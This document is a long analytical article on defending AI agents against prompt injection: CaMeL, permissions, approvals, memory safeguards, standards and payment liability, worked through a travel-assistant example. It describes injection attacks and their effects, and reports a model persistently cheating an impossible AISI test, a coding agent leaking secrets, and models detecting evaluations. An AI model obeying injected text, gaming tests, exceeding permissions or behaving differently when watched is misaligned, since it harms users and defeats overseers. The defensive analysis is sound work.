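Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in outside text, as OpenAI did with its ranking of messages. Google's security team collects newly discovered attacks, generates variants of them and trains Gemini on the results. Gavish says this training has lowered the success rate of attacks without making Gemini less efficient at routine work, but he gives no figures.

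Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack thousands of times, so its size is a poor measure of how useful it is for training.

Other measures change what the model receives. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) describes three common ones. A detector scores incoming text for risk and rejects anything above a threshold. The application can also repeat the user's request after the outside text, or put separators around that text. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured how often GPT-4o finished the user's tasks on AgentDojo while under attack:

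| Defence | All tasks completed | Travel tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 50.0% |
| Detector | 32.0% | 34.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 69.9% | 57.4% |
| Marking outside text | 66.2% | 55.0% |

The detector nearly halved the completion rate. If a detector rejects the organiser's email because of one suspicious sentence, the assistant also loses the conference dates in that email. The other two measures raised completion, probably because the agent abandoned the user's task less often. These figures are for a 2024 model. In some AgentDojo tasks, the attack overwrites information that the agent needs, so no defence could succeed.

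In late 2025, adaptive attacks defeated most of the published model-level defences they were tested against. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because attackers will look for the other 5%. Blocking known phrases is even weaker, according to David C, because there are endless ways to reword an attack. He recommends marking outside text, which makes attacks harder, and watching for failed tool calls, which may come from someone still refining an attack.

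Training and filtering also do little about misleading text that contains no instruction. A detector built to find instructions would find none in a false claim that a hotel is five minutes from the conference centre.

### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, assumes that hostile text can fool a model and restricts what happens next. It builds on the "dual LLM" design that Willison proposed in 2023. One model sees the user's request and controls the tools, while a second, quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools.

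The CaMeL paper identifies a gap in the earlier design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. An attacker who has altered the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The assistant then follows the correct steps but sends the document to the wrong person.

CaMeL closes this gap by tracking where each piece of information came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with an email reminder. The Lisbon request would work in much the same way:

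1. The first model reads the user's request and writes a short program: find the organiser's email, extract the dates, look up hotels, choose one and pay. It has seen no outside text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the first model.
3. The program passes the email to the quarantined model and asks for the dates in a fixed format. An instruction hidden in the email can't make this model send or buy anything, because it has no tools.
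4. The interpreter labels the dates as coming from the email. Anything the program works out from them gets the same label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might let the program enter the dates on a hotel's website but require the user's approval before it pays an account whose details came from a web page.

A hostile hotel page can't add a step to this program, because the model that wrote the program never reads the page. The page could still corrupt a value used in one of the steps, and the policies address that risk.

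### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's drawbacks depend heavily on the model. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, CaMeL stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but the agent completed only 30% of its ordinary tasks and used more than seven times as many tokens as an undefended one. The paper proposes a rival defence, and a small model is likely to struggle to write a whole program in advance, as CaMeL requires.

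Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models, including newer ones, in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. On AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The strongest models' completion rates also fell less than most on a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinator assigns work to specialised agents. On that version, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

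Most of that improvement came from two older models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Adding CaMeL to GPT-5.5 can therefore help only against attacks that this benchmark doesn't contain. Such attacks probably exist, since contestants in Gray Swan's Arena successfully attacked every model they were given.

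Tasks fail under CaMeL mainly because the model has to write its program before it sees any results. An ordinary agent that finds the nearest hotel full can search further out, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for a full hotel. In some of the AssetOpsBench tests, an agent that couldn't find the requested data returned data for a different machine or period, and the program carried on regardless. A travel assistant could book a hotel for the wrong weekend in the same way.

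*The LLMbda Calculus* (Peters-Gill et al., 2026) reports tests of CaMeL with and without its policies. Without them, CaMeL's protection varies greatly with the kind of attack, and in one category 138 of 141 injections got through on the model MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the completion rate fell sharply.

CaMeL also protects only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this by asking a coordinator agent to send a coworker a summary of job applicants on Slack, after planting an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinator treated the database text as data, but then included it in a message to a notification agent, which took the whole message as its user's request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Sending instructions and data through separate channels stopped every attack in the multi-agent benchmark, but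 lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average.

### Attacks that break no rule

CaMeL fixes which actions an agent can take, but outside text still influences how the agent chooses among them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. In one of the paper's attacks, an advertisement posed as a cookie notice. The agent's program had a step for dealing with cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site, taking only actions that the program allowed.

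The adapted system kept at most 57% of frontier models' performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Its programs had to anticipate many more situations than the programs for AgentDojo, and averaged 41 tool calls instead of about five.

*The LLMbda Calculus* discusses a similar weakness in an AgentDojo travel task, where the agent quotes hotel reviews word for word. One review contains the attacker's text, so the benchmark counts quoting it as a successful attack, even though a user who asked about reviews might want to see it. Four independently designed systems fail on much the same few cases, which the paper calls the "semantic limit" of defences that track information.

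A policy can stop the travel assistant from paying an unknown account, but it can't be used to tell whether a review is honest. The 148-euro hotel is real and within the user's budget, so a recommendation slanted towards it passes every check. Ordinary code could sort the hotels by price and distance, which would make this kind of manipulation harder, and the assistant could show the source of each claim, but a hotel could still lie about the noise.

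### Smaller permissions

Least privilege means giving a system only the access and powers its present task needs. David C endorses a simple version, in which a model processing text from someone should have its privileges reduced to that person's. A hotel guest has no right to open the user's mailbox, so an assistant reading the guest's review shouldn't be able to open it either.

Developers can apply this rule by dividing the work among several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues split their benchmark's 28 travel tools among four agents, so the hotel agent can search for and reserve rooms but can't read mail. This isn't enough if a coordinator passes hostile text along, as in the test with job applicants. Willison describes a stricter pattern, in which a separate agent reads each file and returns only "relevant" or "not relevant". A hostile file can still be misclassified, but its instructions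 can't reach the next agent.

Restricting an agent's permissions can reduce its performance much less than CaMeL does. *Bounded Agents* (2026) found that restricting the permissions agents delegate lowered task completion on AgentDojo by 8.6 points. In *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), agents on the same benchmark took 1.2 times as long with Progent, which controls their privileges, as with no defence. They took 3.7 times as long with the paper's own defence and 7.3 times as long with another, Drift. But the paper reports that its own defence was much more secure than the other two.

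Writing the rules is harder than enforcing them. *Bounded Agents* traced four failures to missing rules about pairs of actions, which are easy to overlook when each action seems safe by itself.

Removing one part of the lethal trifecta is a blunter restriction that needs no detailed rules. Willison thinks it is the only safe option for people who combine tools from different suppliers.

### Asking the user

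An assistant can ask for approval before it does something risky. CaMeL can do this before sending mail to an unfamiliar address, and Google's Workspace products ask users to confirm some actions. But people who see many such requests begin to accept them without reading them. Willison points out that even careful people have lapses. The security researcher Troy Hunt, for example, fell for a phishing attack when he was jet-lagged.

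Suppose an assistant asks for approval 20 times a day, and one request in 10,000 comes from an attack. The user would see a hostile request about once every 500 days, among thousands of harmless ones, and few people would still be reading the requests closely by then.

Hostile requests can also look harmless. Most users would refuse to send a passport scan to a stranger, but many might approve a three-euro booking fee, or a note that they prefer a certain travel company. If a hijacked model writes the request, it can misdescribe the action, so it is safer for ordinary code to display the recipient, the amount and the exact data that would leave the system.

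The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies in four other countries, advises that designers or operators decide which actions need approval. A hijacked agent that made this decision itself could exempt a payment to the attacker. The guidance reserves approval for actions that are hard to reverse or where a mistake would be serious, which also limits the number of requests.

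### Safeguards for memory

A system can record where each memory came from and when it should expire. If the travel assistant's memory records that the name of an "official provider for emergency bookings" came from a web page, the assistant can treat the name as that page's claim rather than the user's preference. Peters-Gill and colleagues similarly warn that when agents keep their conversation history, text from an earlier job may be untrusted.

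Expiry limits how long a planted entry can do harm. Under the worst-case assumptions that gave 37 compromised sessions out of 100, only about 9 would be compromised if each entry expired after ten sessions, including the one in which the assistant saved it. Copies would have to keep the original's expiry date, because otherwise planted text could last indefinitely if an agent kept copying it into new entries.

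Expiry also deletes genuine preferences, so the user has to repeat them. A developer could exempt notes that the user dictated, if the system can reliably identify them.

### Coverage of the six threats

| Defence | Threats it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Training and filtering | All six, by making the model less likely to obey | Attacks that get through, and false statements that contain no instruction |
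| CaMeL with policies | Information gathering, intrusion, malware, and fraud in which the agent pays | Manipulated content, and tasks that fail because the program didn't foresee a problem |
| Smaller permissions | Information gathering, fraud, intrusion and malware; limits on computing use also help availability | Manipulated content, and misuse of permissions that the task needs |
| User approval | Information gathering, fraud and malware, if requests are rare and clear | Manipulated content, loss of availability, and requests that look harmless |
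| Memory safeguards | Lasting intrusion, and manipulated content that depends on a planted note | Attacks that finish within one session |

Fraud aimed at the user is also hard to stop, because it can work without a payment tool or access to private data. When Bing Chat offered a false gift card, the fraud required only that the user trust the answer.

### The travel assistant with its defences on

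A cautious user could apply all five kinds of defence to the Lisbon request. He types in the conference dates himself, so the assistant doesn't need his mailbox. The assistant runs on a model trained to resist injection. Separate agents read the hotel pages and return only prices, distances and the number of free rooms. The program includes two fallback searches and stops if both fail. The assistant can make only one payment, of at most 150 euros a night, to a hotel he has approved. Its notes about the trip expire when he gets home.

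A hostile review can no longer make the assistant forward the user's mail or buy a "booking key", but a hotel can still move up the list by giving a false distance.

He gives up a lot of convenience in return. The assistant won't see the organiser's email about a discount code or a change of dates. It can't warn him that guests complain about building work next door, because the agents return no free text. If both fallbacks fail while he is asleep, the last room may be taken before he wakes up. The assistant also won't remember next year that he liked the hotel.

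These losses seem reasonable for an assistant that can access a mailbox and a payment card, but less so for one that only suggests restaurants and can access neither.

### Official guidance and industry standards

On 1 May 2026, the US cyber security agency CISA, the National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released joint guidance on AI agents for governments, infrastructure operators and industry (CISA, 2026). It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. According to the guidance, filters and other input controls can only "partially mitigate" many common risks. It advises that, until security practices mature, organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly and should put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

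Giving an assistant access to a whole mailbox and a payment card is hard to reconcile with this advice. The agencies aren't against AI, though, and in July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting it to improve their cyber security.

Google offers assistants that read people's mail, and it relies on several layers of defence. Gavish describes fixed rules that require confirmation, clean up web addresses and control which tools an assistant may use in sequence. When a new attack appears, Google can change these rules faster than it can retrain a model. It tests improvements by simulating attacks on Gmail, Docs and other products with and without a given defence. Gavish's account doesn't include the results, so outsiders can't judge how much each layer contributes.

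Developers who want to enforce rules on agents from different suppliers may need separate controls for each product. In *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, Fogel (2026) notes that an agent may move through a code editor, a tool server and a web application in one job, but its controls don't follow it. Fogel's company, Pillar Security, helped found the Agent Control Standard, an open specification launched on 27 May 2026. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that the standard's contributors had donated it to OWASP.

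The standard defines "hooks", points where an agent must pause for a check. A hook fires when the agent receives input, calls a tool, stores a memory, runs code or starts another agent. Policy software then allows, denies or modifies the action before it takes effect. The standard also covers records of what an agent did and inventories of its components. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is a separate project with a similar purpose and the same initials.

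A common set of hooks should make it easier to reuse one policy across products, but someone still has to write a good policy. For example, when the assistant tries to save a note that the user prefers a certain travel company, the hook lets the software refuse. The software can do so sensibly only if it has a record that the preference came from a web page.

### Can prompt injection be solved?

The optimists in this debate put their hopes in system design. In 2025 Willison called CaMeL the first mitigation he had seen that claimed to provide strong guarantees, and he hoped that good default settings and a clear interface could make general-purpose assistants secure. *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025), on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, called CaMeL an important advance. Later results give this view some support. CaMeL tends to reduce the performance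 of stronger models less, and *The LLMbda Calculus* reports near-perfect security with no loss of task completion for a system called RANDORI.

Even so, CaMeL's developers wrote that prompt injection was not fully solved, partly because users have to write and maintain CaMeL's security policies. Gavish says prompt injection is not a technical problem that can be solved once and then left alone.

David C thinks the vulnerability to prompt injection may never go away, and advises against using an LLM in any system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. In June 2026, OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's LLM list, wants developers to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled and to put enforceable limits on what it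 can access and do.

The two sides agree on much of what to build. CaMeL itself assumes that its quarantined model can be fooled, and David C cites it as one of the first major publications on secure design. The two sides disagree about whether such designs can make an assistant with broad access safe enough for ordinary people, who won't write policies and may approve any action it requests.

The history of SQL injection partly supports both. Such attacks are now rare on websites, but only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults, and David C fears that AI products will cause a similar wave of breaches. Programmers also had a dependable fix to adopt, and LLM developers still don't have one.

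For now, the safer assumption is that models will keep mistaking data for instructions. Users who assume this may put up with some unnecessary restrictions if a cure arrives, but users who rely on a cure that never comes could lose their private mail or their money. Even a cure would solve only part of the problem, because a model that never mistook data for instructions could still treat a dishonest hotel review as accurate.

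## Which questions about autonomous agents remain unanswered?

In 2023 Greshake and colleagues studied chatbots and simple assistants, which they saw as a first step toward autonomous agents. They left the security of agents built for planning to later researchers. They asked whether attackers gain more by hijacking a central agent or several separate ones, and whether an injection can spread between agents. They also asked whether a model that reflects on its own output can reinfect itself, and whether a hijacked agent can deceive a model that supervises it. The study also left open how often attacks succeed over a long conversation and how many users they deceive.

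### The 2023 list today

Researchers now have tests for agents that plan. According to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), Agent Security Bench covers more tools, settings and kinds of attack than AgentDojo. WASP, a benchmark for web agents, distinguishes attacks that make some progress from attacks that reach their goal. *RAISED* (2026) describes a newer benchmark of open-ended tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, where the agent has to plan as it goes.

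These benchmarks measure how often an attack succeeds, but not how much planning adds to the damage. To find out, researchers could give a weak planner and a strong one the same access, hijack both and compare the damage.

An attack's success over a long conversation is harder to measure because it also depends on what the user says. Yang and colleagues tracked planted text across several sessions, but they used prepared tasks, and no suspicious user questioned the agent.

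There is even less evidence on whether these attacks deceive users. In the 2023 demonstration, one of the researchers played the victim. In Gray Swan's Arena, a model judged whether the agent's reply hid the attack. Neither shows how many ordinary people would be deceived.

On the deception of supervisors, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that many of the properties that help monitors catch an agent's misconduct are weakening (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

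| Question from 2023 | Status | Work that moved it | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How secure are agents built for planning? | Partly answered | AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench, WASP, the Arena | How much planning adds to the damage |
| Is a central agent a better target than separate ones? | Partly answered | Nassi and colleagues; Papadopoulos and colleagues | The same attack tried from both positions |
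| Can an injection spread between agents? | Answered: yes, in closed tests | Cohen and colleagues; Lee and Tiwari | Evidence from real users' systems |
| Can a model's own output reinfect it? | Partly answered | Dong and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | Tests that separate the model's words from the attacker's |
| Can a hijacked agent deceive its supervisor? | Partly answered | Taylor and colleagues | Tests with agents that an outsider has hijacked |
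| How often do attacks succeed over a long conversation? | Partly answered | Yang and colleagues | Conversations with real users |
| How many users do attacks deceive? | Partly answered | The Arena, with a model as judge | Human judges |

### Self-induced injection

When Bing Chat wrongly summarised an article in 2023, Greshake and colleagues suspected that its own earlier answers might be "re-poisoning" it. In the travel assistant, this could happen as follows:

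1. A hostile review makes the assistant tell the user that the hotel nearest the conference has closed.
2. The application adds this statement to the context window as the assistant's own message.
3. The assistant reads the message at every later step and plans around it, perhaps by searching only in another district.

Deleting the review at this point would not remove the false statement. A filter that screens outside text would not catch it either, because the assistant wrote it.

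Studies of agent memory have found that agents copy planted text into new notes or save their own faulty reasoning, which makes the problem last longer. An attacker's text triggered this behavior in those studies, so they don't show how much the agent's own words contributed.

Researchers could separate the effects of the planted text and the assistant's earlier answers by running the same conversation in four versions, with the text kept or deleted and the answers kept or corrected. If the error continued after they deleted the text and stopped only when they corrected the answers, the answers alone would be enough to sustain it.

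### When is the same action an attack?

Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that whether an action is a security breach depends on its context. For example, a user tidying up and a saboteur may ask an agent to delete the same file in the same words. A cooking assistant should follow a recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F, even though the instruction comes from a stranger.

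They write the context of an action at step t as

C_t = (p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t, E_t, S_auth,t, G)

Here p is the user's request, Tr_{t−1} is the list of actions and results so far, M_t is the agent's memory and E_t is the state of the outside world. S_auth,t is the set of sources whose identity the system has confirmed, and G is a map of who may access or influence what. An action is secure only if it passes four tests in that context.

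| Test | What it asks | A failure on the Lisbon request |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | Do the steps so far still serve the user's request? | The assistant starts shopping for luggage |
| Action alignment | Does this particular action serve it? | The assistant opens a medical letter while looking for the conference dates |
| Source authorisation | Did the instruction come from someone entitled to give it? | A hotel review decides which of the user's cards to charge |
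| Data isolation | May this information go to this destination? | Another customer's assistant learns the user's budget |

Under this definition, an indirect prompt injection fails both the action test and the source test. The organiser's email telling delegates to book through a certain page is not an attack, because booking there serves the user's request.

The framework relies on "oracles", ideal components that always give the right answer. One identifies which inputs caused an action, another traces where each input came from, and three more determine what the user wants and whether the agent's behaviour serves it. Siu and colleagues don't claim that anyone can build these, and they call the first an open problem in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The framework also assumes that trusted sources and permitted flows of information are already defined, and that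 one agent works for one user.

The formula is also flawed because its source test has no effect. The test excuses an instruction from an unconfirmed source if the resulting action serves the user's request, but the formula already requires every action to serve that request. Any action that meets this requirement therefore passes the source test. In one example from Siu and colleagues, instructions on a recipe website specify which stored payment method a cooking assistant should use. They call this a violation because only the user may make that choice, but they also say that the action passes both alignment tests. By their formula, it then passes the source test too.

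Like CaMeL's policies, the four tests would also approve the slanted recommendation of the 148-euro room.

Siu and colleagues support their approach with results from AgentDojo, where a detector and a tool filter cut successful attacks by 86% and 88%, while marking outside text or repeating the user's request cut them by at most 28%. They attribute the difference to how directly each defence checks whether the agent is serving the user's goal. This is weak support, because elsewhere they describe detectors and tool filters as matching patterns. Their review of 87 papers is more useful, because every documented attack failed at least one of the four tests, although they acknowledge that future attacks may require more tests.

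A better benchmark would present each action in two contexts, one where it is legitimate and one where it is not, and specify who has authority and where information may go. Several people should judge each case before any software does. If they disagree about a tenth of the cases, no automatic check can satisfy everyone on those.

### Permissions that go out of date

Suppose the user approves paying a hotel 444 euros for three nights. While the assistant fills in the form, the website changes the account that will receive the money. The approval was valid when the user gave it, but it no longer covers what the assistant is about to do. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In Siu and colleagues' example, an agent confirms who owns a file, and someone replaces the file before the agent uses it.

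The agent's own later actions can also undermine an earlier permission. It might copy a sensitive file into a shared folder for a good reason, then open the folder to everyone for another good reason, which would expose the file.

Days can pass between an agent getting permission and acting on it. An agent might see an administrator's password while repairing a test system on Monday and use it on the live system on Friday. Siu and colleagues point out that benchmarks usually clear the agent's memory between tasks, so they can't detect this.

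Some products turn a single approval into a standing one. Anthropic's Claude Code asks before it runs commands on a programmer's computer, and one possible answer is "Yes, and don't ask again", according to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026). If the programmer chooses it, Claude Code saves the approval in a file. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public code repositories, and another 1,160 in places such as older versions of projects and saved chats with agents. No attacker had to trick the agent, and the programmers did not agree to publish passwords when they agreed to let a command run again.

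*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes controlling what data an agent can access from controlling what it may do, and applies the second kind of control when the agent acts. EU payment rules already do something similar for most online payments by requiring the bank to tie the customer's authentication to a specific amount and recipient. If the recipient's account changes, the authentication no longer matches the payment.

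This is harder to apply to a request such as "find somewhere pleasant and book it", because the user has named neither the hotel nor the price. It is also unclear which of the user's permissions an agent should pass on when it delegates a task to another agent, and Siu and colleagues' framework doesn't specify this.

Researchers don't yet know how often an agent will go ahead with an action when conditions have changed since the user approved it. They could measure this by changing a price, a recipient or a permission between approval and action. Repeating the test with an agent that checks again just before acting would show how much the extra check helps. Something could still change in the short time between that check and the action, but for payments, the bank can prevent this by refusing any that differ from what the user approved.

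### Attack or error?

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead collected all the variables stored on the computer and leaked working passwords. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions, and it later acknowledged the leak.

This looks like an error. The assistant ran into an obstacle and searched too widely for a way around it. But a hostile instruction in one of the files it read could have produced much the same record of actions, since attackers also want agents to search widely for passwords.

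An assistant's admission that it followed a particular instruction doesn't prove that the instruction caused its behaviour. A model can give a plausible explanation without having access to the real cause, and Siu and colleagues warn that its account of which instructions it followed may be a rationalisation.

They distinguish injection from "task drift", in which an agent strays from its task without an outside instruction. They count it as drift when a cooking assistant buys a new skillet because a recipe recommends a brand. But if the recipe's writer earns a commission on skillets, the recommendation may have been included to prompt that purchase, and the assistant's actions would be the same either way.

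Accidental leaks are so common that deliberate ones could go unnoticed. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) describes a leak that affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. In 2025, code published with AI help exposed secrets at twice the rate of code published without it, according to *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (OECD, 2026).

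If an agent leaks data by mistake in one session out of 10,000, and because of an attack in one out of 1,000,000, about 99% of leaks are mistakes. An investigator who always attributed leaks to agent error would be right about 99% of the time but would miss every attack.

People could also make the opposite error and mistake a model's own actions for an intruder's. AISI describes a cybersecurity test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at AISI. No information leaked, but someone who saw only the alert might reasonably have suspected an intruder.

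The best evidence of what caused a single leak would come from replaying the session many times with and without the suspicious text. If the assistant leaked passwords in 30 of 50 replays with a certain file and in none of 50 without it, the file was almost certainly the cause. Investigators can do this only if the system has kept a full record. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a record that traces the source data through each decision to its effect, with an entry whenever one agent hands work to another. Replaying a large random sample of leaks would show what share of them are attacks.

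### What tests show when models suspect a test

Developers test agents to learn how they will behave for users. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported results from AISI's pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

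Considering the possibility of a test is not the same as behaving differently because of it. But if suspicion makes a model more careful, a low attack success rate could be misleading. Let s be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, a the attack success rate in those runs, and b the rate in the others. The measured rate is

m = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of trials, and attacks succeed in 1% of all trials. If suspicion makes no difference, the success rate against an unsuspecting model is also 1%. If a suspicious model resists every attack, all the successes come from the other 4% of trials, and the rate there is 1% divided by 4%, or 25%. The same test result fits both rates. This is only an illustration, since the 96% doesn't come from a test of prompt injection, and a model may also suspect a test while it is working for real users.

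Some evidence suggests that a model's knowledge of tests affects its results. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) cites a study from the same year whose title gives its finding, *Models that know how evaluations are designed score safer*. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) ran eight experiments on 37 open models. The researchers still found signs of awareness after rewording the tests, and could change these signs by altering the model's internal activity. The paper argues that different benchmarks measure different aspects of awareness, so one low score doesn't prove that a model can't recognise tests.

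A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore examined both how well four models from 2025 could distinguish tests from real use and how inclined they were to do so. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to detect unstated suspicion that it is being tested.

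Tests of agents can also mislead. *AgentCanary* (2026) found that models' results on a fixed set of direct injections did not fully predict how they responded when the attack adapted to their replies. Some failed more often, while others became more cautious. Reports of real incidents are also limited evidence. Anthropic described models that took unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that this shows such failures can happen, but not how often they happen in ordinary use.

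A field trial would provide better evidence. Users could agree to have harmless instructions planted in their real accounts without knowing when, while researchers plant the same instructions in a conventional test. If the agent obeyed them equally often in both settings, its ability to recognize tests would matter little for prompt injection. If it obeyed more often in the real accounts, the attack success rates that developers publish would be too low.

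### Who bears the loss?

Suppose a hostile web page gets the travel assistant to pay 400 euros to a criminal. The assistant uses the user's card and login, so the bank has no reason to doubt the payment.

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, who bears the loss from a payment depends on whether the user authorised it. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment promptly, and the customer's share of the loss from a stolen or misused card is at most 50 euros, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If the customer denies authorising a payment, a record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove that they did.

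The user can argue that he consented to a hotel booking and not to this payment. The bank can reply that he gave the assistant his card and that the bank couldn't have known what limits he had set. It might also argue that giving an AI system the login was grossly negligent. The directive dates from 2015 and doesn't mention AI agents. In November 2025 the EU's institutions agreed on a replacement that strengthens refund rights for people deceived by criminals posing as their bank, which is different from a web page misleading an assistant.

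Small thefts may be easier because banks may skip the usual authentication for many online payments of up to 30 euros. A three-euro payment for a "booking key" might go through without the user being asked to authenticate it.

US rules for debit cards and bank transfers raise a similar difficulty. Regulation E doesn't treat a transfer as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. If a court treated the assistant as that person, the user could bear the loss. If it held that the criminal had made the transfer, the bank might have to refund it.

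The user might instead claim against the assistant's developer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still cover earlier ones. The developer can't reduce its liability to the victim just because a third party exploited the defect.

But the directive covers individuals only for death, injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use professionally. If a hijacked assistant deletes family photographs, the owner may have a claim. Stolen money alone doesn't qualify, nor does a breach of privacy, so most of the thefts that worry users fall outside the directive. Victims would have to rely on contract, data protection or national liability law.

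Where the directive applies, the user must still show that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. A developer might argue that no one can yet build an assistant that resists every injection, but the directive's defence for undiscoverable defects seems not to apply, because developers have known of this weakness for years. A court could still decide that reasonable users expect some risk, particularly if the developer warned them and limited what the assistant could do.

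Proving what happened may be as difficult as interpreting the law. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues that AI systems undermine accountability when people can't monitor them. Under the directive, courts can help claimants by ordering a developer to disclose evidence and by presuming a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Payment law has no equivalent presumption about an agent's behaviour, so a dispute with the bank may depend on records that only the developer holds.

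For Europe, the most useful ruling would be one from the EU's Court of Justice on whether a payment is authorised when an agent makes it on a stranger's instructions. A second ruling could establish whether an assistant that obeys such instructions is defective. Until then, banks and developers could publish how many claims over such payments they receive and how many they refund, which would show who bears the losses.
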